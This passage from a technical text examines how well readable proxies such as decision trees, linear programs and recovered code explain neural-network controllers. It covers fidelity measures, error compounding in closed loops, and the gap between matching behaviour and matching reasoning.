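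where v and a are speed and acceleration, f marks the front car and o marks our own. The root of the tree asks a question that a driver might ask: if we accelerate for one step while the front car brakes as hard as it can, and then brake too, will the gap still be large enough? Suppose that both cars are travelling at 4 and a step lasts one second. Accelerations in the model are −2, 0 or 2, and the minimum speed is −6, since the cars can reverse. By the time both have reached minimum speed, the gap has shrunk by 22. Accelerating is therefore allowed only if the present gap exceeds the required minimum by more than 22.

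Ashok and colleagues report that the 11-node tree, not the three-node one, was so explainable that they found a bug in the original model of the cars, from which Uppaal Stratego had computed the strategy. The tree thus helped them check the assumptions behind the controller. This is an anecdote from the tool's developers, but it is a concrete case of people reading a controller and learning something they had missed.

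The example depends heavily on two conditions that a neural controller doesn't usually meet. First, the table lists every state of the model, so the tool can make the tree match it exactly. A developer with a trained network has no such table unless she divides the states into a finite grid and runs the network on each point. Second, the team knew the equations that determine the right answer and could supply them as tests.

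### How size defeats the reader

Some controllers don't shrink as much as the cruise control. Ashok and colleagues reduced a heating controller for ten rooms from 26,244 states to a seven-node tree, but their tree for a truck with a trailer still has 31,499 nodes after determinisation.

Some of the four tasks remain feasible even when a tree is large. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a reader gets from the root to an action by answering ten yes-or-no questions, so she can still compute the output for any one state and list the ten conditions that led to it. But to find everywhere that the action changes, she has to keep track of 1,023 tests and how they combine. A large tree can therefore explain single decisions well enough while giving its reader little idea of the policy as a whole.

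One response is to explain a network in smaller pieces. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) use decision trees that each predict the response of one neuron from the state of the system. Each route from the root of a tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "the angle is below this value and the speed is above that one". They used small networks of six types on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged "HalfCheetah" run, and steering a car from camera images.

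Each neuron's list of rules is short. The network types averaged between 3.9 and 6.0 rules per neuron for HalfCheetah and between 3.9 and 5.5 for the driving task. For the pendulum, most types averaged about five. But understanding the network requires combining these lists. In the pendulum network with fully connected layers, the team interpreted a layer of four neurons. At five rules each, that makes about 20 rules for a system with two state variables. Rules from different neurons can also conflict, as when one requires a quantity to be at most 3 and another requires at least 4. Even a complete set of rules does not directly give the controller's command, because the rules describe neurons.

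Another response is to remove repetition. A decision tree may contain the same group of questions in several branches, and a reader has to work through each copy. Chakraborty and colleagues convert the tree into a *predicate decision diagram*, in which branches can rejoin, so that one copy serves them all. They compare it with a diagram built from single bits, where the test "temperature is at most 19" takes at least five separate questions. Their measure of success is

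(bit-level diagram − predicate diagram) / (bit-level diagram − tree)

with each term standing for a number of decision nodes. If the bit-level diagram had 1,000 nodes and the tree 200, a predicate diagram of 296 nodes would score 0.88. The average score was in fact 88 per cent, and in half the cases the predicate diagram was no larger than the tree. That is a large improvement on bit-level diagrams but only a modest one on trees: on average, the predicate diagrams were 77 per cent smaller than the bit-level ones, and trees were already 73 per cent smaller.

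The original table often covers only some of the possible states, and the method fills in the rest with whatever actions make the diagram smallest. If a reader asks a "what if" question about a state outside the table, the diagram's answer therefore comes from this compression step rather than from the controller.

A third response is to cut branches off. Ringer and Tokic fit trees of up to 1,024 leaves to trained networks and then prune the trees. Their own pruning method runs the tree as a controller, counts how often the system visits each node, and removes the least visited nodes. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the cut only if the reward has not fallen too far. For the cart and pole, this shrank the tree to six leaves without loss of performance.

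On a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft with continuous thrust, the results were less tidy:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves earned a higher average reward than the one with 126. Rewards spread roughly 90 to 165 points around these averages, so small differences mean little. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes improves a tree by removing branches that fit the training data too closely.

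That helps someone who wants a small controller more than someone who wants an explanation of the network. The method checks whether each cut preserves the reward, but not whether it makes the tree less like the network. It also starts by cutting the branches for unusual situations, which may be the ones a developer most needs. A higher reward doesn't mean that a tree resembles the network more closely, either. In another version of the landing task, the unpruned tree had an average reward of 233 and the network it was fitted to had an average of 149, so they evidently behaved differently.

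### Whether counting leaves measures understanding

Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves, but they question this measure because a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its attributes are easier to understand. The cruise-control trees support this. The 11-node tree is nearly four times the size of the three-node tree, but a reader can learn much more about the strategy from it, and its tests correspond to something a driver would recognise.

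Leaf counts also leave out what is inside each node. A linear program has no branches, so it counts as a tree with one leaf. By that measure, the car's program, with three constants, is as interpretable as the proxy for the platoon of eight cars, with 128. Counting constants distinguishes the two, but it would not detect the missing unit in the steering program, which changes the formula's meaning without changing its length.

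dtControl partly allows for this by letting the user give simple tests priority over complicated ones. She can set it to use a weighted sum of several inputs only when that sorts the states at least twice as well as a threshold on one input. The factor of two is her own judgement about what is easy to read. She can also choose each test by hand, and prefer one that makes sense to her over one that gives a smaller tree.

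Chakraborty and colleagues give two arguments for preferring smaller explanations. The first is Occam's razor, which they take to mean that the smallest explanation is the best. The second is that merging repeated parts makes an explanation easier to read, as avoiding duplicate code does in software. The second argument is plausible, and an experiment could test it. The first is weaker here, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations that account for the same facts, and the three-node tree is smaller than the 11-node tree because it leaves some of the facts out.

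### Testing readers instead of programs

The direct way to find out whether people understand a program is to test them. Wang and colleagues rely on a user study by Lage and colleagues (2019) of how people used decision sets, which are explanations made up of separate if-then rules. Wang and colleagues report that people's response times and satisfaction were closely related to the size of the explanation and the number of newly defined concepts in it. This gives some support to using size as a measure, since people seem to find larger explanations slower and less pleasant to use.

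Someone who reads a program quickly and is satisfied with it may still be wrong about the controller. Ringer and Tokic write that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, but the two works they cite are a position paper on classification models and an essay on the concept of interpretability. Neither is a user study of controllers. Ringer and Tokic also say that controlled user studies are still needed to show whether their pruned trees help people.

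A useful study of the steering program would ask two groups of developers to predict the network's steering command in a set of new states. One group would first get the program, and the other would only watch recordings of the car. The states should include some where the program and the network disagree, because developers who trust the program will get those wrong, perhaps with great confidence. The study should score the answers against the network's commands, since scoring them against the program would measure only how well the developers can do the arithmetic. Under this scoring, a developer who relies on the program alone can do no better than the program does, however well she reads it.

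## How closely a proxy matches its controller

How closely a proxy matches its network is usually called *fidelity*. A fidelity figure means little without the measure used and the states tested, because fidelity can vary widely with both. A program that drives a car, for example, can match its network well in the middle of the road but badly at the edge.

### Four measures of fidelity

*Output error* compares the two controllers' commands in the same states. Write π(s) for the network's output in state s and p(s) for the proxy's. Over N states, the mean absolute error is

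MAE = (1/N) · Σ |π(sᵢ) − p(sᵢ)|

and R-squared, the measure behind the wind-farm model's figure of 57 per cent, is

R² = 1 − Σ (π(sᵢ) − p(sᵢ))² / Σ (π(sᵢ) − m)²

where m is the network's average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect match. A proxy that always outputs the network's average gets 0, and one that does worse than this gets a negative score.

The same errors can look small by MAE and large by R². Suppose a network outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in four states and the proxy is off by 0.1 each time. The MAE is 0.1 and R² is 0.8. If the network instead outputs 0.45, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55 and the proxy is again off by 0.1 each time, the MAE is still 0.1 but R² is −7. The network's output hardly varies in the second case, so a constant would have been a much better proxy.

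To measure *trajectory agreement*, the developer runs the car in closed loop twice from the same position, once with each controller, and records how far apart the two runs are at each step. *Equal reward* compares only the controllers' total scores on the task. *Agreement on violations* is the share of starting states from which both controllers satisfy the safety specification or both violate it.

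These measures can disagree. If the network drives half a metre to the left of the centreline and the proxy half a metre to the right, both stay on the road and receive the same reward if it is based on distance from the centreline, but their cars are always a metre apart. If the network's car drifts to 1.99 metres from the centreline and the proxy's to 2.01, their trajectories are almost identical, but only the proxy's car violates the specification.

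### Synthify's alignment test

Shi and colleagues report two of these measures for their eight systems. They ran the networks and the proxies for 1,000 time steps, rescaled the outputs to lie between 0 and 1, and calculated the MAE. They also counted the spurious violations in 50 trials of the search. All figures are averages over ten repetitions.

| System | Output error (MAE) | Spurious violations |
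|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Quadcopter | 0.10 | 6.3 |
| Four-car platoon | 0.11 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 0.14 | 4.4 |
| Eight-car platoon | 0.18 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Cart and pole | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| Oscillator | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 2.1 |

Shi and colleagues describe the average difference of 0.19 as strong functional alignment and cite earlier studies that accepted differences of a similar size. But that figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If a network's outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a proxy that always output 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25. The programs' average error is only about a quarter lower, and the programs for the oscillator and the cart and pole do worse.

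The real outputs may not be evenly spread, but the MAE alone still sets an upper limit on R², because the mean squared error can never be smaller than the square of the MAE. If the outputs were evenly spread, their variance would be 1/12, and the edited wind-farm model's MAE of 0.19 would allow an R² of at most 0.57. The oscillator's program can't have an R² above 0.36 however its network's outputs are spread, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is never above 0.25.

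The self-driving program has the lowest error of the eight, at 0.07. Its R² could be as high as 0.94 if the outputs are evenly spread, or below zero if they barely vary, which is a real possibility for a car. If the car settles on a straight course within the first 100 steps, nine-tenths of the steps in the average are steady driving, where large errors are easy to avoid.

The rescaling also leaves the size of the error unclear, because Shi and colleagues do not say which minimum and maximum they used. If they used the regulator's limits of −10 and 10, an average error of 0.07 is 1.4 units of steering. That is larger than any command the steering program gives on the road, which is at most about 1.2 in either direction if its angle is in radians. If they used the range of outputs seen during the run, the error could be far smaller. If they rescaled the network's outputs and the program's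 outputs separately, each to its own range, the error would be zero even for a program that always steered half as hard as the network, or always steered a fixed amount further left.

The MAE also depends on which controller was driving the system, because the formula compares the two outputs at the same time step. If each controller drove its own copy of the system, the copies soon reached different states, and the MAE includes differences in trajectory as well as output error. Two identical controllers that each produce a smooth wave, a quarter of a cycle apart, would have an MAE of 0.45. This effect could have inflated the oscillator's 0.40, in which case its program matches the controller more closely than that value suggests.

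Across the eight systems, programs with larger output errors tended to cause fewer spurious violations, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues expect. The correlation is about −0.5. The oscillator has the largest error and no spurious violations, while the quadcopter has the second-smallest error and the most spurious violations. A developer who knew only the output errors would have ranked these programs badly by their number of spurious violations. However, eight systems are too few to generalise from, and for any one system a closer program may still cause fewer spurious violations.

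A rival tool that searched with the real networks found violations in 99 per cent of trials on both the oscillator and the quadcopter, so how easily the networks fail doesn't seem to explain why the program's crashes are more often real on the oscillator. The difference probably lies in the plants and their specifications. A small steering error can determine whether a system breaks its safety limit if it passes close to that limit, but even a large error doesn't change the result if the system was going to break the limit anyway.

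The count of spurious violations measures how often the program crashes when the network doesn't, but it leaves out the cases where the network crashes and the program doesn't. Every trial ended with a real violation, so about 50 of the program's 56 crashes were real for the quadcopter (89 per cent), and 50 of about 53.5 for the car (93 per cent). A program can score well on this measure and still miss most of the network's crashes. Suppose the network drives off the road from 100 of 1,000 starting states, while the program crashes from 40, including 38 where the network also crashes. Then 95 per cent of the program's crashes are real and its verdict matches the network's in 936 of the 1,000 cases, but it misses 62 of the network's 100 crashes. When failures are rare, overall agreement can be even higher while the program misses nearly all of them.

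The program also changes during the count, because Synthify refines it after each spurious violation. A low count therefore covers several versions of the program and may not hold for the one a developer would read.

### How small errors add up

In a closed loop, today's steering error affects tomorrow's position. Let gap(t) be the distance between the network's car and the proxy's car at step t, and suppose that

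gap(t+1) = k · gap(t) + 0.02

At each step, the loop multiplies the existing gap between the cars by k, and the proxy's steering error adds another 2 centimetres. The gap starts at zero. If k is 0.9, the loop removes a tenth of the gap each step, and the gap settles at 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 metres. If k is 1, the gap reaches 2 metres, the distance from the centreline to the edge of the road, after 100 steps. If k is 1.05, it passes 2 metres at step 37 and reaches about 52 metres after 100 steps. By then the proxy's car has certainly left the road, and the formula no longer describes its motion.

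A simplified plant shows where k comes from. Suppose the car's distance from the centreline follows d(t+1) = a·d(t) + b·δ(t), the network steers by δ = K·d, and the proxy steers by δ = K·d + e, so that its output error is e in every state. Subtracting one run from the other gives

gap(t+1) = (a + bK) · gap(t) + b·e

so k is a + bK, which depends on both the plant and the controller, and b·e is the push. Two proxies can have exactly the same output error e and end up 20 centimetres or 50 metres from their networks because they drive different plants.

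The direction of the errors also matters. With k at 1, a proxy that errs by 2 centimetres to the left at every step is 2 metres off after 100 steps. A proxy whose 2-centimetre errors alternate between left and right is never more than 2 centimetres off. Both have the same MAE because it ignores the sign of the errors.

A proxy can also have the wrong slope, which changes k. Suppose a is 1.2 and b is 1, so that the car drifts outwards unless something steers it back. A network with K = −0.22 has k = 0.98 and slowly brings the car back to the centreline. A proxy with K = −0.18 has k = 1.02. If both start 0.1 metres from the centreline, their first commands differ by only 0.004, but the proxy's car leaves the road at step 152. On recordings of the network's driving, the proxy's errors would be small and would shrink over time, because the network steers the car towards the centreline, where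 the two formulas nearly agree.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's errors in imitating an expert can compound even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The learner sees only recordings of the expert and does not know how the plant behaves. Their proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own plant stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings do not reveal which plant the learner has. If the learner imitates the expert closely, it risks destabilising the plant. In the worst case, the error when the learner controls the plant is larger than the error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

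In one simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a network trained to copy the expert drifted further and further from it, and doing nothing worked better in the long run than any of the learned policies. Their theorem covers smooth, deterministic imitators, including linear formulas. It does not apply directly to Synthify, which can run the plant and query the network in new states. They also show that plain imitation works if the recordings cover a wide enough range of states. The risk therefore applies mainly to developers who have only a recording of careful driving.

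### Output error as a guide to driving

Self-driving researchers have measured how well output error predicts driving performance. Their models imitate a human driver or an automated expert instead of a network, but the problem is the same as for a proxy. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in a simulated town, saved each at several stages of training, and compared its steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed. Among the half with the lowest steering error, the correlation between mean squared error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value.

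The choice of states made a large difference. When the recordings included moments where the expert had to recover from a random jolt, the correlation rose to 0.54. Adding views from two side cameras, which show the road as if the car were pointing the wrong way, raised it to 0.77. Changing the formula also helped: absolute error gave 0.61, and checking only whether the model steered in the same direction as the expert (left, right or straight on) gave 0.65.

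Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The first tended to get turns wrong. Turns take up few steps of a long recording, so even a large mistake there barely changes the average error.

Codevilla and colleagues expected a steady error in one direction to be worse than random noise, for the reason in the 2-centimetre example, so they tried adding up the errors over several steps before taking the absolute value. To their surprise, this did not improve the correlation. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) instead feeds the predicted and correct commands through a model of how a vehicle moves and compares the resulting paths. Differences between these paths tracked driving success better than errors in the separate commands did. A running total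 of steering errors is only a crude estimate of where a car ends up, which may be why it did not help in the earlier study.

The direction of an error was also informative for drones. In *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for aerial navigation, the average error in the predicted end position had a correlation of only 0.18 with the collision rate, compared with 0.51 for errors in the direction of turning. In two groups of cases with similar average errors, the drones hit an obstacle 37.2 per cent of the time when the clearance around it shrank and 13.1 per cent when it grew.

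Larger and newer driving models still show a gap between performance on recorded scenes and performance in closed-loop driving. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several models on recorded scenes and in a closed-loop simulator. Of the five models that had no closed-loop training in that simulator, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, had the lowest score on the recordings (82.0) but the highest in the simulator (0.377). The model with the highest score on the recordings (93.7) scored 0.349 in the simulator. Openpilot ran with a speed-control layer that the team had built, which may have helped it.

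In a second simulator, openpilot had the best no-collision score of the seven models compared but the worst route completion. Gao and colleagues attribute its no-collision score to frequent stalling. A stationary car gets the same result as a safe driver on nearly every collision test, which is another reason not to rely on agreement about violations alone.

### Equal reward, different behaviour

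Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, tested whether two controllers that earn the same reward are interchangeable, using a pendulum that a motor has to swing up and hold upright. The reward is never positive, and a large negative total means that the pendulum spent a long time away from the top. A deep network averaged −149 over 100 attempts, and a one-line formula from earlier work, with about as many symbols as the steering program, averaged −150.

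They then changed how the simulator calculates motion, but not the pendulum. A simulator moves forward in small steps, and at each one it has to update the speed and the angle. The original version updates the speed first and uses the new speed to update the angle. The alternative uses the old speed. Both are standard approximations to the same physics, and this is what happened to the average rewards:

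| Controller | Original simulator | Changed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −703 |
| Formula fitted to the network, then tuned for reward | −165 | −659 |
| Ten-neuron network fitted to the deep one, then tuned | −157 | −304 |

When the formula from earlier work controls the pendulum in the changed simulator, the pendulum sometimes swings for ever without settling at the top. Cyranka and colleagues proved by computer that these endless cycles exist and are not rounding errors. On a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the score of a formula they had fitted to a network fell from 334 to 220 after a similar change, while the network's score stayed at about 382.

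The formula from earlier work was not fitted to this network, so its results only show that equal reward is a poor guide to equal behaviour. The fitted formulas are closer to Synthify's proxies. Cyranka and colleagues produced them in two stages. First they searched for a formula that matched the network's outputs on states from its training. This formula performed poorly as a controller, with an average reward of −1,061. Then they adjusted its constants to raise the reward, which reached −165, but nothing in this second stage keeps the formula close to the network.

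An average over 100 attempts can also hide very bad individual runs. Cyranka and colleagues searched for the worst starting states and found one from which a fitted formula scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. This equals −1,000 × π², the score for a pendulum that hangs straight down throughout. Both of their fitted formulas output zero when the pendulum hangs at rest, so the motor never starts. The worst score they list for the deep network in the same simulator is −426.4.

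They conclude that simple controllers are less robust than large networks. Two small tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but the results matter to someone reading a proxy. If a formula has an endless cycle that its network lacks, the reader may report a fault that the network doesn't have.

### Unfamiliar states

A proxy can match its network throughout the states used to fit it and still be wrong elsewhere. Suppose a network steers by δ = −tanh(d), where d is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the proxy is δ = −d. Within half a metre of the centreline, where the tanh curve is almost straight, the two never differ by more than 0.04. But the curve flattens further out, so at the edge of the road, 2 metres from the centreline, the network outputs −0.96 and the proxy outputs −2.

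In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Within that range, the formula had an R² of about 0.65 against the network's predictions. The R² was about the same for the top tenth by income but fell to 0.289 for the bottom tenth. The same formula can therefore match a network much more closely for one group than for another.

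Eshbaugh attributes the fall in R² to strongly nonlinear behaviour in the network at low incomes, but it could also occur because the network's outputs vary less there. R² depends on the squared error divided by the variance of the outputs, so it falls when the variance shrinks, even if the errors stay the same size. A mean squared error of 0.10 gives an R² of about 0.65 when the variance is 0.29 and about 0.29 when the variance is 0.14. A developer who compares regions of the state space by R² should also check the MAE.

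A proxy can match its network closely and still perform much worse. Eshbaugh's linear formula for medical insurance costs had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the actual costs, its R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs. The formula reproduced most of the network's behaviour but lost what made the network better than a simple model. For a controller, the 8 per cent of variance left unexplained could be the sharp correction near the canal.

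It is not even safe to assume that a simplified model will err on the side of caution. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied small language models that had learned to close brackets in the right order. They simplified part of each model's internal calculation and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. Unlike the steering program, these proxies are altered copies of the network, and the models do not control anything. The test is still relevant because it compares a simple version with the original on cases new to both.

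On familiar bracket patterns, one heavily simplified version of the model made nearly the same predictions as the original every time. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underrated the model. A different simplification matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better than it when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, which would have led people to overrate the model.

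Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that had learned to complete Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for tasks that need precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. However, they found no noticeable gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, so unfamiliar code does not always make the match worse.

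For the self-driving car, a developer can compare the network and the program across the whole road, not just in the familiar states. Headings from −90 to 90 degrees in one-degree steps and distances from −2 to 2 metres in 10-centimetre steps give 181 × 41 = 7,421 states. She can run both controllers on all of them and map the difference, which would reveal an error at the canal's edge that an average hides. She would still have to run both in the closed loop to find out what the differences lead to. The eight-car platoon has 15 inputs, and ten values for each would give 10¹⁵ states. She can only sample from these, so her fidelity figure will depend on which states she chooses.

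## Whether matching behaviour explains a decision

Suppose a developer has compared the steering program with the car's network and found that their outputs agree closely. The car steers sharply, she reads the program, and she reports that the network steered that way because the car was far from the centreline. Her argument is:

1. The proxy gives nearly the same outputs as the controller.
2. The proxy's logic is readable.
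3. So the proxy's logic is why the controller acted.

The first two statements don't cover how the network arrives at its outputs, so the conclusion needs the further premise that two controllers with the same outputs must reach them in the same way.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that much of the research on testing explanations of language-processing models relies on what they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is harmless to assume that the same reasoning always gives the same predictions, and this lets a developer reject any proxy whose outputs differ from the network's. But she needs the other half of the assumption, that the same predictions always come from the same reasoning, to argue that a proxy explains the network's decisions because its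 outputs match. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption so that people can discuss it, and leave whether it is true to later work.

### Three reasons for the same steering

Imagine a car whose angle and distance, in suitable units, are equal in every state it visits. Here are three programs that could steer it:

- two-input program: δ = 0.2 · angle − 0.3 · distance
- distance-only program: δ = −0.1 · distance
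- angle-only program: δ = −0.1 · angle

The two-input program is roughly the steering program without its constant. Whenever angle and distance are equal, all three give exactly the same command. But a developer who reads them gets three different accounts of it. When angle and distance are both 1:

| Program | Output | Contribution of angle | Contribution of distance | Output if the angle had been 0 |
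|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Distance-only | −0.1 | none | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Angle-only | −0.1 | −0.1 | none | 0 |

The three programs differ on whether the angle raised the output, lowered it or had no effect. All three are readable and give the same output on every visited state, so at least two of them must give the wrong reason for the network's decision, however the network computes its output.

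There are infinitely many such programs, since any two coefficients that add up to −0.1 will do. In a search like Synthify's, the score would depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, so the search would correct the sum and leave the difference between them roughly where the random starting values put it. A reader who compared the coefficients would therefore learn mostly about those starting values.

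The actual steering program may still be right, because Synthify starts the car from random states. If those states include enough different combinations of angle and distance, they determine both coefficients. But milder versions of the problem are likely in any closed loop, because a competent controller makes its own inputs depend on each other. For example, a car far from the centreline will usually be heading back towards it.

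### Queries that tell the programs apart

The outputs of any two of these programs differ by a fixed multiple of (angle − distance). The multiple is 0.2 for the two-input and distance-only programs, 0.3 for the two-input and angle-only programs, and 0.1 for the distance-only and angle-only programs. Testing another million states with equal angle and distance would therefore not help distinguish them. A single query with an angle of 1 and a distance of 0 would, because the two-input program outputs 0.2, the distance-only program 0, and the angle-only program −0.1. If the network outputs −0.1 for that query, only the angle-only program still matches it.

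The query has to be far enough from the usual states to tell the programs apart. If the developer counts outputs within 0.1 of each other as a match, the distance-only and angle-only programs match unless angle and distance differ by more than 1.

Whether the car can get into such a state depends on the plant. Suppose that at each step

new angle = angle + δ and new distance = distance − 0.1 · angle.

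If the distance and the angle both start at 1, the command is −0.1 and both become 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. They stay equal under all three programs, so an undisturbed drive from such a start will not reveal which program is steering. If a gust of wind then makes the angle 0.01 larger than the distance, the gap grows by 30 per cent per step under the two-input program and reaches 1.9 after 20 steps. Under the distance-only program it grows by 10 per cent per step and reaches 0.067, and under the angle-only program it stays at 0.01. A developer who has chosen the wrong program as the explanation will therefore make wrong forecasts after a gust. In this plant, she can identify the right program in advance by starting the car with unequal values or overriding a command.

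In other plants she can't. If the new distance were distance + δ, angle and distance would always change by the same amount, and a car that started with them equal would keep them equal under any controller. The same would be true if one sensor supplied both inputs. A network accepts any two numbers, so she could still feed it an angle of 1 and a distance of 0 and see which input it responds to. But training never rewarded or penalised any output in that state, so the response may be an accident, and no drive will depend on it. If she only cares about states the car can reach, the three programs predict equally well and she has no reason to prefer one of their explanations.

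### When every output agrees

The three programs may not be just a result of incomplete testing, and even a proxy that matched the network everywhere might not explain it. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, build such proxies for certain networks. They convert each network into a decision tree and prove that the tree chooses the same action as the network for every possible input.

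Their method applies to networks that choose from a short list of actions and whose hidden neurons are *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is a straight line on either side of its switching point. The tree first tests whether each neuron is on or off. Once these states are known, every output is a linear formula in the inputs, and the tree only has to test which output is largest. The algorithm leaves out any test whose result is already determined by earlier ones, which keeps the tree smaller.

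Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and one hidden neuron, which computes z = max(0, x₁). The three outputs are 0.001, 0 and z, and the network takes the action with the largest output. If x₁ is zero or less, z is 0 and the network takes action 1. It also takes action 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 0.001, and it takes action 3 if x₁ is above 0.001. The tree therefore tests whether x₁ is above 0 and, if so, whether it is above 0.001, but no part of the tree corresponds to z.

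The team wanted to speed up verification while keeping the network in control when the system runs. They converted controllers for the cart and pole and for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get out of a valley. Each conversion took less than a minute, and verification then ran up to twice as fast for the cart and pole and up to 21 times as fast for MountainCar.

An exact tree makes the first statement of the developer's argument as strong as it can be, but it may weaken the second, because a program that matches exactly isn't guaranteed to be readable. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the tree's size grows as a power of the layers' width, which is slow compared with earlier methods. But for two inputs and hidden layers of 300, 250 and 200 neurons, like those of the self-driving car, the main term in the worst-case formula is still about 28 trillion. The actual tree could be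 far smaller, and the method doesn't directly cover a continuous steering command.

When the tree is small, as in the example, a developer can use it to answer every "what if" question about the inputs correctly, which is enough for many purposes. For instance, if x₁ had been zero, the network would have taken action 1, while changing x₀ would never have made a difference.

The tree does not explain how the network produces those answers. For example, two small steering networks could have neurons that output their weighted sums unchanged. One network has a single neuron that computes −0.1 · distance. The other has one neuron that computes 0.2 · angle − 0.1 · distance and another that computes −0.2 · angle, and it adds the two results. The angle cancels out, so both networks give the same output for every input and have the same perfect proxy. But if a fault disables the neuron that computes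 −0.2 · angle, the car starts to respond to the angle. Further training, or rounding the weights to fit a smaller chip, could also disturb the cancellation. Examining the proxy would not reveal this risk, but testing the network's internal activations could.

The exact proxy isn't unique, either. In the example from Chang and colleagues, the test for whether x₁ is above 0 marks the point where the hidden neuron switches on, although the action doesn't change there. A tree that tested only whether x₁ is above 0.001 would match the controller just as exactly, but nothing in it would correspond to the neuron. Neither tree explains why training produced a threshold of 0.001.

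### Recovering hidden programs from behaviour

Nobody can look up a neural network's true reasoning and compare it with the proxy's. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task in which the hidden controller is itself a program, so the correct answer is available as code. The benchmark has 75 such programs, 15 for each of five games, including poker and a robot battle. Language models wrote them for tournaments, and the longest have more than 440 lines.

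The learner is also a language model, and it has five rounds to write a program that behaves like the hidden one. In each round it observes the hidden program playing 20 opponents and gets a list of the states where its current program would have acted differently. It can also write up to five opponents, called probes, to provoke informative behaviour, but it can't place the hidden program in a state of its choice. A developer who can influence a plant but can't set its state directly is in much the same position.

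BattleSnake is a game in which each player steers a snake around a grid in search of food. In one run, GPT-5 suspected that the hidden program always headed for food, but in one state the snake went up when that rule would have sent it left. GPT-5 then looked for states in which a vertical move and a horizontal move would both bring the snake closer to food, because different tie-breaking rules lead to different moves there. Like the query with an angle of 1 and a distance of 0, these states help distinguish between candidate programs. GPT-5 concluded that the hidden program rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food and prefers vertical moves when there is a tie.

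Rahmani and colleagues scored the recovered programs on matches that the learners had not seen. The hidden program played, and the recovered program had to choose an action in each of the same states. The distance between the two actions runs from 0 to 1, and the score is

1 − D_min / D₀

where D₀ is the average distance for a simple starter program and D_min is the learner's best average across the five rounds. If the starter's distance was 0.50 and the learner got it down to 0.14, the score would be 72 per cent.

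In the main comparison of twelve models, GPT-5 scored highest, at 71.9 per cent, and GPT-oss-120b scored lowest, at 33.8 per cent. No model scored 99 per cent or more on more than seven of the 75 programs. GPT-5.5 reached 83 per cent with different agent software and more reasoning effort. Scoring each learner on its best round raises the scores somewhat, because in 16 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the final program was worse than an earlier one.

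The team also compared learners with and without probes, using four models. By their count, probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, though their table of averages shows worse results with probing in five. The average gain was small, a reduction in distance of 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained most. Probing is of little use to a learner that can't work out which experiment would separate its hypotheses, and weaker models often wasted their probes. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, frequently submitted an opponent that did nothing.

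These scores measure behaviour, and Rahmani and colleagues do not claim more. They point out that different programs can behave almost identically, so a recovered program may be one of many that fit. A second experiment also measured behaviour. Five language models, three of which had also been learners, wrote strategies to beat 20 of the hidden programs, chosen because the learners had recovered them well. The models won more often when given the recovered code than when given no code, and more often still when given the true source code. The recovered code was therefore useful, but it could be useful without sharing the hidden programs' logic, because a strategy can exploit an opponent's predictable behaviour whatever causes it.

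Rahmani and colleagues have the source of all 75 programs, so someone could test the missing premise directly by checking whether each recovered program relies on the same inputs and rules as the original. The games would still be an easier case than the car, because the behaviour in every game is known to come from a readable program, and a neural network's behaviour may not.

### Rudin's case for replacing the network

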